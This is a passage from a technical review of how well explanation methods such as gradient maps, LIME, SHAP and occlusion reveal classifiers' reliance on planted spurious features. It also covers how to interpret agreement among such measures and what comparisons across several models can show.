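The first figures are less encouraging when compared with the second. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps resembled the ideal map more closely when the model ignored the tag than when the model used it. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have had about the same reason to report a problem whether or not the model used the tag.

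Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of spurious and normal models on images without the tag, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know about it. For hands, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that such maps would not reliably alert an auditor. This is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for it. Two normal models with different random starting values might also produce maps that differ this much, and an auditor seldom has a normal model for comparison.

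### A detector trained on explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity index is a poor measure. In their trial with artificial maps, pure noise had a similarity of 0.965 to the ideal map, where a perfect map would score 1. Adebayo and colleagues had measured values near 0 for random images, so the index evidently depends heavily on what the maps look like.

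Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a network to detect, from an explanation, whether a model used a planted artefact. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models in each group and tested it on explanations from the other 30. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance.

The artefacts were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image, and the images were simple computer-generated shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes collections. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the detector scored 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise on dSprites, and at least 0.98 for all three on 3dshapes. Lists of influential training examples gave scores between 0.68 and 0.89, and a method that extracts human-readable concepts gave scores between 0.57 and 0.74.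 On 3dshapes, the detector was almost always right even about heatmaps of images that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to its class, although a person would see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps.

These results show that explanations can carry information about a spurious feature that people fail to see, but they do not give an auditor a way to extract it. The detector learned from 140 models with known answers, all trained on the same task and with the same artefact, whereas an auditor has one model and no known answer. The detector may also have picked up a side effect of training on altered images, so its success does not show that the heatmaps pointed to the artefact.

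### The watermark study

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked what makes a planted feature score highly. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions, using 4,800 photographs of each animal. In the confounded condition, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In the balanced condition, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help predict the class. The third condition had no watermark. The table shows each model's AUC (AUROC in the paper), averaged over 25 combinations of data split and starting values.

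| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row tests reliance directly. The confounded model's AUC was highest, at 0.92, where the watermark predicted the label, and fell to 0.79 where it did not. The balanced model scored about the same whether or not the watermark predicted the label.

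The researchers then applied five explanation methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). All five work backwards through the network from its output. (Gradient SHAP shares a name with KernelSHAP but relies on gradients.) For each resulting importance map, the researchers divided the average pixel importance in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. If the maps reflect what a model has learned, this ratio should be much higher for the confounded model than for the balanced one.

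The ratio was hardly higher for models from the confounded condition than for those from the balanced condition. It was about 1 for images without a watermark and about 2 for the same images with one, however the model had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, while the difference between the confounded and balanced conditions explained at most 3%. Models trained without any watermarked images had the highest ratios. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the model, gave results similar to those of the five methods.

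In a further test, the researchers changed only the image encoding, giving bright pixels low numbers and dark pixels high ones instead of the reverse. The retrained models performed as well as before. With Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area, and with integrated gradients it did so in two of the three conditions. The formula for integrated gradients partly explains this. It multiplies the network's sensitivity to a pixel by the difference between the pixel's value and a baseline, often 0, so a pixel with a high number can score higher than an equally influential pixel with a low one.

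Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps mainly reflect how conspicuous a structure is. A high score on the watermark was almost no evidence of whether the confounded or the balanced model had produced it, which is a serious problem for an audit. But this does not prove that all the importance was false. The models trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on watermarked images, so the watermark must have changed their outputs. The balanced models may have used the watermark to correct the pixels underneath, which is the suppressor effect again. The researchers also discarded the signs of the scores, which might have helped distinguish the models, because only the confounded model had a reason to treat the watermark consistently as evidence for "dog".

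This study did not test occlusion or permutation importance, so its result does not automatically apply to them. Occlusion measures an actual change in output, so a pixel does not gain importance merely because its value is high. If a model ignored the watermark and the replacement had no effect of its own, the occlusion score would be exactly 0. Occlusion could still produce the same false alarm if covering the watermark with a grey square disturbed the model. Covering the watermark in both the confounded and the balanced model would test for this. The probability of "dog" should fall consistently in the confounded model and move in no particular direction in the balanced one.

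### Tests that include LIME

Zhou and colleagues tested one perturbation measure, LIME, with planted features. They trained 100 networks on bird photographs with random labels. Each network's positive photographs had one of five planted changes: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a strip of shifted colours or a strip of noise. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy and so must have used the change. They then measured the share of each map's total importance that lay within the area where the change could appear, which should have been close to 100%.

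None of the five methods, including LIME, consistently came close to placing all of the importance in the altered area. The best, a gradient version of SHAP, placed an average of 69% there when the area covered 40% of the photograph, where a random map would have placed 40%. Requiring all of the importance is a strict standard, since an auditor might well notice a watermark that received only half of it. Still, the methods' success depended heavily on which change the researchers had planted, and an auditor cannot know that in advance.

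The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. For LIME, this is because it can cover a watermark but cannot create one by covering an empty corner. If a network outputs "negative" only because the corner is empty, greying out the corner still leaves it without a watermark. The output may therefore not change, and LIME would miss the corner's importance.

LIME did better on text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented words to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one invented word meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In the second, these words determined the label only if a third invented word was also present. In the last, both words always appeared and their order determined the label. The researchers trained BERT and an older type of network called an LSTM. On test texts where only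 the invented words predicted the label, models trained with those words were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original texts were 50% accurate.

The next table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top. With one planted word, this is the share of texts in which that word ranked first. With two, it is the average share of the pair that ranked in the top two. The ranges cover three collections of texts. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text, and the gradient score is the length of the gradient for each word.

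| Method and model | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LIME, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
| Gradient, BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient, LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |

LIME found a single planted word almost every time, without needing a list of suspect words. It did worse on pairs of planted words, where a score of 0.5 can mean that it always found one word and never the other. The gradient score was better than LIME on BERT but mostly worse on the LSTM, so a method that passes this test on one network may fail it on another.

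The choice of replacement mattered here too, as premise 2 would suggest. For a word in context in short film reviews, LIME scored 0.88 on BERT when it replaced words with the token for an unknown word, but 0.62 when it used BERT's special masking token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT's training on the task included the unknown-word token but not the masking token. LIME's score on BERT also rose with the number of altered copies, from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.71 with 3,000 for ordered pairs in long reviews.

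All these figures are for models that used the planted words, so they show how often LIME finds a real shortcut but not how often it would point to one that the model ignores. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) provide some evidence on such false alarms in *XAI-TRIS*. They generated small images in which only a T-shaped or L-shaped figure predicted the label, and tested sixteen methods on three kinds of model. LIME often failed to produce sensible maps for any of the three. When the background was smoothed so that neighbouring pixels were correlated, most methods put more importance outside the figure, and an edge filter did better than nearly all of them in two of the four tasks. However, the benchmark counts all importance on the background as an error, even on suppressors that the model used.

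The nearest equivalent for permutation importance is Jabbour and colleagues' test of DEPICT on classifiers built or trained to depend on known concepts.

### Features that nobody has named

An auditor who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag hardly needs an importance map. She can add the tag to some images and count how many predictions change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues computed the spurious score. Maps would be most useful for finding features that nobody suspects, but the evidence on that use is discouraging.

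Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. One group knew there might be spurious signals and the other did not. Participants saw either SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, TCAV scores, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images.

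Among participants who did not know about the spurious signals, the median rating for a spurious model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made people slightly more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who did know, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad or training images, and only TCAV lowered it to 2. But TCAV can test for a tag only if somebody has already thought of tags and collected pictures of them.

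A rare feature may not appear among the examples an auditor looks at. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in 0.3% of the film reviews used to train the language model GPT-2 as a classifier. One name appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. To confirm reliance, they replaced the actor in each test review with the planted name that had the opposite association, and average accuracy fell from 77% to 44%. If 0.3% of reviews contain a planted name, a random sample of 100 will contain none about three times in four. A global importance score could also miss the reliance. Shuffling actors' names among all the reviews would add or remove a planted name in at most 0.6% of them, so these names could raise the error by no more than 0.6 percentage points, and an auditor might well conclude that the model doesn't rely on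 them.

A method may also divide the image into segments that do not isolate the feature. Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation algorithms from ACE, a method that searches for concepts automatically. The algorithms isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images the team examined and did not work for stripes or blur. LIME also divides a photograph into segments before covering any of them, and Zhou and colleagues warn that its segmentation algorithm may ignore a faint artefact.

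Some newer methods try to make the search more systematic. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance over a whole dataset, and tests whether the rankings differ among three models. This avoids judging maps one at a time, but it needs suitable models for comparison. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses gradients to trace a prediction back to regions of particular training images, and reports that this exposed planted patches that conventional maps missed. With both methods, a person still has to recognise from the result that the region should not influence the prediction.

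### Features without a location

A hospital tag has edges and a position, but a blurred background or an unusual exposure is spread over much of the image. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, gradient maps had similarities of 0.47 to 0.88 to the ideal map for the tag, and only 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur, even though the models used both. (An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for a blur model under a differently labelled measure, so the lower figures need some caution.)

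Clark and colleagues ran a second study on a feature that affects every pixel. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal images and brightening half of the vehicle images. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images and 0.64 when brightness no longer went with the label, a much larger drop than in the watermark study. To test whether the explanations reflected this reliance on brightness, the researchers stored lightness as a separate channel and measured its share of the importance. With four of the five methods, the share was higher for bright images and lower for dark ones, however the model had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in altered images only when the model had learned to use it, as a good method should.

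Occlusion can understate a spurious feature that is spread across the whole image. Suppose that brightening a photograph raises a network's probability of "vehicle" by 40 percentage points, in proportion to the average brightness. An auditor divides the photograph into 100 squares and covers them one at a time with grey of normal brightness. Each square accounts for a hundredth of the effect, so each scores 0.4 points. If covering a wheel lowers the probability by 5 points, the wheel stands out on the map and the brightness looks like faint background noise, although it contributes eight times as much. LIME would have the same problem, because it also scores each region separately. To measure the full effect, the auditor would have to think of brightness and change it across the whole photograph at once.

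Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before any real audit. Developers first train models that are certain to use a known feature, and check that their chosen measures find it. They can also vary how often the feature appears with the label, as *Hide and Seek* (2026) does at eleven rates from 0% to 100%, and check that the scores change accordingly. The watermark study gives a reason to include models trained on data where the feature is present but does not help predict the label. Without them, a dry run can reveal misses but not false alarms. Clark and colleagues warn that a conspicuous planted feature can make a method look better than it is, so a measure that finds a bright watermark may still miss a slight difference in exposure between images from two hospitals.

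## What agreement among measures adds as evidence

Most people who use importance measures run more than one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their work, and 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction. They hope that an error in one method will not recur in the others. The value of agreement depends on this assumption, which is premise 4. If it holds, three measures that flag the same spurious feature can make reliance on it very likely, but if the measures share the same errors, the second and third can add nothing to the first.

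### Measuring agreement and subtracting chance

Of the 25 interviewees, 24 thought that the scores were not comparable, because LIME reports the weights of a linear formula and SHAP reports shares of a prediction. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these comparisons. The last column of the table below gives each measure's average for two random rankings of seven features, with the top five compared and each sign equally likely.

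| Measure | What it records | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that appear in both lists | 71% |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 14% |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 36% |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 7% |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two full rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0 |
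| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order | 50% |

Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants that has only seven features. Any two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three, so the overlap cannot be lower than 60%.

A common correction for chance is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. An 80% overlap on COMPAS would give (0.80 − 0.71) / 0.29, or about 0.3. In a test on news articles, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text, so random lists would share about 25%. Two gradient methods shared 61%, which gives 0.48, a stronger agreement than the 80% overlap on COMPAS would be.

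Chance matters even more for yes-or-no verdicts. If two indices each flag 10% of images as spurious, independently of each other, they both flag 1% and both pass 81%. They agree on 82% of the images although neither has anything to do with the other. (For verdicts, the corrected figure is called Cohen's kappa, and here it is 0.)

Agreement about the whole list can also hide disagreement about the one feature under suspicion. If two measures rank ten features identically, except that a hospital tag comes first in one ranking and fourth in the other, their rank correlation is 0.93, but only one ranking has the tag in its top three. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a similar case with a credit model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's first feature, whether the applicant owned a home, was eleventh under SHAP. An auditor should therefore record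 what each measure finds about the suspect feature and treat the overall correlation as secondary.

### How far several alarms raise the probability

The idea that agreement supports a result is much older than machine learning. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) applies it to explanation methods and quotes the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". How much support agreement adds depends on how independent the methods are, as an example with invented numbers shows.

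Suppose that 20% of models rely on the suspect feature, and that each measure flags 80% of the models that rely on it and 30% of those that do not. Among 1,000 models, one measure would flag 160 correctly and 240 incorrectly, so a flagged model has a 40% chance of relying on the feature.

Suppose three measures all raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, this happens for 0.8³ = 51.2% of the models that rely on the feature and 0.3³ = 2.7% of the others. That is about 102 correct triple alarms and 22 false ones, so the probability that a model with a triple alarm relies on the feature is 83%. If the three measures always give the same result, the second and third add no information and the probability stays at 40%.

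| Results | Independent errors | Identical results |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 40% | 40% |
| Two alarms | 64% | 40% |
| Three alarms | 83% | 40% |
| One all-clear | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Three all-clears | 0.6% | 6.7% |

Measures are independent in the sense meant here if, among models that do not rely on the feature, a false alarm from one measure does not make a false alarm from another more likely, and the same holds for misses among models that do. Good measures will still agree with each other, because they all respond to whether the model relies on the feature.

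Real measures probably lie between the two columns. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) criticises an earlier analysis of varied evidence for comparing only full independence with full dependence. Partial dependence can give a probability below both columns' figures, 40% and 83%. Suppose a shared fault, such as a reaction to grey squares, sets off all three measures in 20% of the models that do not rely on the feature. Other false alarms occur independently and bring each measure's false-alarm rate up to the same 30% as before. Correct alarms are still independent. Three alarms now give a probability of 39%, slightly less than one alarm alone.

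This happens because a triple alarm distinguishes the two kinds of model poorly. A single alarm is 2.7 times as likely when the model relies on the feature (80% against 30%), but a triple alarm is only 2.5 times as likely (51% against 20%). When the model does rely on the feature, at least one of the independent measures often misses it, whereas the shared fault always triggers all three. Even if the shared fault affected only 10% of the models that do not rely on the feature, the probability that a model relies on it after three alarms would be 54%, instead of 83% without the fault.

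Agreement among all-clears is just as vulnerable to shared errors. If all three measures miss together in 10% of the models that rely on the feature, which is half of each measure's misses, the chance of reliance is 6.9% after three all-clears and 6.7% after one. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon make the general point that lines of evidence can rest on different materials and assumptions without being probabilistically independent, and can then jointly support a hypothesis less than one of them would alone.

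Very high agreement can be a sign that measures share errors. With the rates above, two measures with independent errors would both raise an alarm for 20% of models and both give an all-clear for 40%, so they would agree on only 60%. If they agreed on 95%, they would have to be much more accurate than assumed or share many of their errors. An auditor can't tell which from the agreement rate alone, and needs to test the measures on models with planted features. If a measure highlights a watermark as often in models that ignore it as in models that use it, as some gradient maps nearly did, the probability that a model uses the watermark stays at 20% no matter how many alarms the measure raises.

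The calculation also assumes that the auditor reports every measure. If two measures raise an alarm and a third does not, the probability under independent errors is 34%, lower than after a single alarm. An auditor who left out the third result would calculate 64%.

### Why measures fail together

In an audit for spurious features, different measures are likely to share several causes of error. The simplest is the replacement value, such as the grey square that occlusion and LIME can both use. Filling the tag with realistic tissue, or deleting its tokens, would remove this cause.

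Two methods can also replace feature values differently and still give the model inputs unlike its training data. Permutation importance and the usual form of KernelSHAP both combine values from different patients, which may produce impossible records. Agreement between them therefore does little to rule out a false alarm from extrapolation. Conditional permutation is a better method to pair with either one because it avoids most impossible records.

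Removing one feature at a time mainly causes different measures to miss the same features. In the example of a model that computes max(s, c), occlusion and conditional permutation use very different replacement values, but both gave the tag a score of zero because they left the cloudy patch in place, and the patch could replace the tag.

The list of features is the hardest cause to notice. If an auditor applies five measures to the same 49 squares of a radiograph, none of the measures can show that the network uses the exposure of the whole image, even if all five are right about the squares.

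Some measures agree because they compute nearly the same thing. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, the first from the structure of the decision trees and the second by sampling, so their agreement mostly shows that the sampling worked. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues treat agreement among TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, on the grounds that the three rest on distinct assumptions. Because two of them calculate Shapley values, the three methods provide fewer than three independent checks.

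The results of Krishna and colleagues show the same pattern. On COMPAS, integrated gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input value, and disagreed with the plain gradient. For a linear model and a baseline of zero, the first two methods reduce to the same formula, weight times input value, so their agreement on a network is weak evidence that either is right. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features. Both methods received the same image segments and fit a linear formula to the network's outputs on partly hidden images. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) cautiously treats agreement as a proxy for faithfulness to the model and compares it with a pseudo-random baseline, but also warns that some methods may correlate by design.

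The best second measure is thus one that could expose a specific error in the first. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that probabilistic independence does not capture the kind of diversity that makes agreement valuable, and suggests an account based on ruling out rival explanations. Suppose a grey square over the tag has raised an alarm, and the probability of reliance is now 40%. Assume that in the other 60% of cases the network reacted to the square itself. A second method that uses grey squares would raise an alarm in either case and leave the probability at 40%. Deleting the tag's tokens might raise an alarm in 80% of cases of real reliance but only 10% of cases where the square caused the first alarm. An alarm from that test would raise the probability to 84%, about the same level as three independent alarms did.

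### Token removal and noise on the same photographs

Kang and colleagues compared two measures that differ usefully in how they perturb the input. Their main index for finding spurious correlations deletes one token at a time. For comparison, they added noise to the whole core region of a photograph, then to everything outside it, and divided the fall in the network's confidence caused by the outside noise by the fall caused by the core noise. With either index, a value above 1 counts as a sign that the network relies on spurious features.

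They applied the token index and the noise index to 4,375 photographs from 20 ImageNet categories, using three vision transformers with the same architecture. One was trained on labels throughout, while the other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained on unlabelled images. The token index had two versions, one based on the average fall in confidence per token inside and outside the object, and the other on the largest fall. The table shows how often each version agreed with the noise index.

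| Token index | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 59.5% | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| Largest fall | 62.9% | 77.3% | 67.0% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the two approaches give broadly consistent signals. But they report only how often the verdicts matched, not how often each index flagged a photograph, so readers cannot correct for chance agreement, and that correction could change the conclusion. If both indices flagged half of the photographs, the 79.5% match would correspond to a respectable kappa of 0.59. If both flagged 11.6%, two unrelated indices would match just as often, and kappa would be 0. For the lowest figure, 59.5%, kappa would be 0.19 if both flagged half of the photographs and 0 if both flagged 28%.

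Other results in the paper suggest that only a minority of photographs were flagged, at least for DINO. Among the ImageNet photographs that all three networks classified correctly, DINO's average token index had a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so at most about 7% of them can have exceeded 1. If the token index had flagged none of the 4,375 photographs, a match of 79.5% would mean only that the noise index had flagged the other 20.5%. This is not proof, because the smaller set may differ from ImageNet as a whole. Still, DINO had both the lowest average index and the highest match, as expected if most of the matches were photographs that neither index flagged.

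For an audit, the most useful figure would be how often the noise index confirms a flag from the token index, but this cannot be calculated from the published percentages. Even a high figure would not rule out every shared error. Both indices count whatever lies outside an annotated region as spurious, so the keys around a space bar could trigger a flag from both.

The disagreements are also hard to interpret because the methods differ in more than their replacement values. The noise covers a whole region at once, while the token index removes one sixteen-pixel square and leaves its neighbours in place. If several background squares each contain enough information to identify a lake, noise over the background may lower the network's confidence a lot while no single deletion does. In that case, the noise index would correctly indicate that the network relies on the background, and the token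 index would miss it. But the noise could also have lowered confidence because it was unfamiliar input.

Kang and colleagues also compared token removal with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method based on gradients. The resulting indices never correlated above 0.33. As evidence that token removal was better, they hid the squares each method ranked highest and found that hiding token removal's choices lowered the network's confidence more. When they hid one square from the supervised network, for example, confidence fell by an average of 0.06 for token removal's choice and 0.02 for Grad-CAM's. But a test of a measure can share that measure's assumptions, just as a second measure can. This test strongly favours token removal because token removal already ranks squares by how much confidence falls without them.

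### What disagreement can reveal

Importance measures often disagree. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often encountered this. In tests of six methods on a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants, which means that for those defendants, features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other.

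Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Relying on intuition is especially risky in a search for spurious features. A network that reads hospital tags is behaving counterintuitively, so an auditor who prefers the more intuitive explanation may discard the only one that includes the tag.

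It is better to work out why the methods differ. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between methods that explain the same kind of behaviour to two choices, how a method fills in missing features and how it divides credit among features that work in combination. The paper illustrates both with the model f = 3X1X2 + X3 + 2X4, where X1 averages 0 and X2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability.

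When X1 and X2 are both 1, replacing X1 with random values lowers the output by 3 on average, so a method that removes one feature from the complete input gives X1 a score of 3. A method that starts with every feature random and then fixes only X1 gives it a score of 0, because X2 is negative as often as it is positive and the effects cancel out. The Shapley value is 1.5, halfway between the two. All three scores are correct, and their differences show that the effect of X1 depends on another feature.

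The score for X4 depends on how a method replaces the values of X3. Both features are −1 or 1, and they tend to match. If X4 is 1 and the method fixes only that feature, the score is 2 when X3 varies freely and about 2.76 when the method draws values of X3 that are plausible given X4. The difference comes from the correlation between the two features.

An auditor can use these gaps to find reliance on a feature that several agreeing measures have missed. In the max(s, c) example, removing the tag from a radiograph with both features gives a score of 0, while fixing only the tag and letting the patch vary gives 0.5. If every measure in an audit removes one feature at a time, they will all give 0 and the auditor will see no reason to look further. Adding a measure of the second type produces a disagreement, which is more informative in this case because it gives the auditor a reason to investigate.

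Herbinger and colleagues then divide the data into regions where the methods differ as little as possible. In their example, splitting the data by X2 makes the scores for X1 agree, because X1's effect is 3X1 in one region and −3X1 in the other. Knowing which feature separates the regions is useful, and for a hospital tag that feature might be the cloudy patch. But the agreement within each region is not new evidence, because the procedure selects regions to minimize disagreement.

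*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) applies a stricter standard, treating a disagreement as informative only if the two methods remove features in the same way and use the same baseline and distribution of altered inputs. Its protocol first checks that both methods explain the same output with the same units, such as whole words or image segments, then compares how they fill in missing features. This is the right standard for deciding whether a method is unstable. If KernelSHAP gives two different rankings for the same model and settings, at least one of them has a large sampling error.

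Agreement among methods is evidence of reliance only if they examine the same feature and the same output but have different possible sources of error. Two runs of KernelSHAP with the same settings, for example, should agree, but their agreement only shows that the auditor drew enough samples.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Because disagreement is awkward, researchers have tried to train it away. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* presents a method called PEAR, which changes what a network learns to minimise. In ordinary training, that quantity is the prediction error. PEAR minimises a weighted sum:

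(1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · (disagreement between two explanations)

The two explanations are the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and λ sets the weight given to their agreement. The researchers trained small networks on three tabular datasets, on bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity prices.

Agreement rose after PEAR training, even for methods not used in the training. On the housing data, the gradient and integrated gradients put 87% of feature pairs in the same order after ordinary training and 96% after PEAR. For SmoothGrad and LIME, the figure rose from 56% to 79%. Random rankings would match on 50% of pairs, so agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, corrected for chance, rose from 0.12 to 0.58. PEAR lowered accuracy on the electricity data by less than two percentage points.

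The added term rewards two explanations for matching, regardless of which features the network uses. The reward is the same whether both explanations highlight a hospital tag or both overlook it. After such training, an auditor should expect the two methods to agree whether or not the network relies on the tag, so their agreement is hardly evidence either way.

The researchers checked whether the explanations had become meaningless by adding columns of random numbers to the data and counting how often at least one of them appeared among the five most important features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened for 11.8% of examples after ordinary training and 9.1% after PEAR, compared with more than 98% for random rankings. This is good evidence that the explanations still reflected the network to some extent. However, the network had little reason to use random columns, which don't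 help predict the label, so the check doesn't show whether an explanation would reveal a spurious feature that does.

PEAR may also make networks easier to explain. Networks trained with PEAR behaved more like linear models, for which several explanation methods give similar answers. This can't fully explain the increase in agreement, because weight decay made networks about as linear but barely improved agreement. A developer might reasonably want a network that behaves more simply, but an auditor who finds agreement still has to test whether the network relies on the tag, using a measure that played no part in its training.

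### One method across several models

So far, agreement has meant that several methods give the same result for one model. Practitioners sometimes cite one method giving the same result for several models, which is evidence about a different question. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports a case where the two kinds of agreement differed, in a credit model that combined several simpler models. SHAP gave similar top features for all the simpler models, but SHAP and LIME ranked the combined model's features differently.

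If SHAP ranks home ownership highly in five models trained on the same data, models trained on those data probably tend to use it. This is a reason to suspect that a sixth model uses it too, but does not show that the sixth model does. The models s, c, max(s, c) and min(s, c), for example, relied on the tag to very different degrees even though they gave identical outputs on their training data.

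*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) shows that such differences are common. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, two models that made the same predictions had SHAP rankings with a rank correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type, such as two collections of decision trees, usually had similar rankings, while trees and linear models often did not. One reason is that a linear model cannot represent interactions between features. If an outcome depends on the product of education and experience, trees can learn the product, while a linear model has to spread its effect over separate weights for education, experience and anything correlated with them.

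Thackshanaramana presents this as a problem for anyone who needs to justify a decision, since a defendant could receive a different explanation from an equally accurate model. For an audit of reliance, the differences may be correct, because two models can reach the same verdict by using different features, and a faithful method should then give different scores. Matching scores across models would not be evidence of reliance if the method simply highlighted whatever stood out in the data.

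Comparing models is much more useful when they differ in a known way. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* makes such a comparison with a method called OSCAR. To test whether a network that identifies blond hair uses a person's gender, the researchers compare three networks: the network being audited, a baseline trained on data where hair colour and gender are approximately balanced, and a network trained to recognise gender. They divide each image into regions, rank the regions by importance for each network, and take each region's median rank over all the test images.

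If the audited network and the gender network rank the regions similarly, the audited network may be using gender. But the two rankings might be similar only because the importance method favours the centre of every image. The baseline serves to remove this shared effect. OSCAR calculates a partial correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are once the part that each shares with a third has been taken out:

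(r_TG − r_TB · r_GB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_GB²)]

T is the audited network, G is the gender network, B is the baseline, and r is the correlation between two networks' rankings. If r_TG is 0.8, r_TB is 0.9 and r_GB is 0.85, the partial correlation between T and G, controlling for B, is only 0.15, so most of their similarity is common to all three networks. If r_TB and r_GB are both 0.3 instead, the partial correlation is 0.78, and what the three networks have in common explains very little of the similarity between T and G.

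In the main experiments, the researchers trained the audited networks on photographs of 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. They set up similar links between sex and disease in chest radiographs and brain scans. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the researchers added more of the rare combinations, accuracy rose on the group the networks classified least accurately, which suggests that the networks relied less on the shortcut. The partial correlation also fell, approaching zero for the radiographs and becoming negative for the photographs.

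This response to a known change is better evidence than a high correlation in one network. It also distinguishes a network that uses an attribute from one that merely contains information about it. A simple classifier recovered sex from the internal activity of the balanced radiograph network almost as well as from the heavily skewed one (an AUC of 0.909 against 0.924 for one architecture), although the two networks had very different accuracy on the worst-served group.

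The researchers also used the maps to intervene. They reduced the weight of the regions linked to gender and increased the weight of those linked to hair. For one network, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while with shuffled maps it averaged 21.1%. This strongly supports the map in this case. On radiographs, the same procedure raised this accuracy only from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and slightly lowered it for another. The researchers suggest this is because signs of the disease have no fixed location.

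OSCAR has its own shared causes of error. The baseline removes only the faults of the importance method that affect all three networks alike, and balancing the data does not guarantee that the baseline ignores gender. The statistical test shuffles regions as if they were interchangeable, but neighbouring regions in a smooth heatmap have similar scores, so the results may look more significant than they are. The method also requires aligned images, enough data to train two additional networks, and a label for the spurious attribute, which means someone must already suspect that attribute.

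## What a transparent proxy model can show

An auditor can read the weight of a hospital tag directly from a transparent proxy model, but that weight describes only how the proxy uses the tag. How much the auditor can infer from it about the deep network depends on what the proxy learned to predict and how closely its predictions match the network's on the inputs that matter.

### Two kinds of proxy

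A surrogate is a proxy trained to predict the deep model's outputs. Its developer runs the deep model on a set of inputs and fits the proxy to the results, a procedure called distillation. Other proxies learn from the original labels, without using the deep model. In the pneumonia example, a surrogate would learn to predict the probability that the network gave each patient, while a label-trained proxy would learn to predict the diagnosis.

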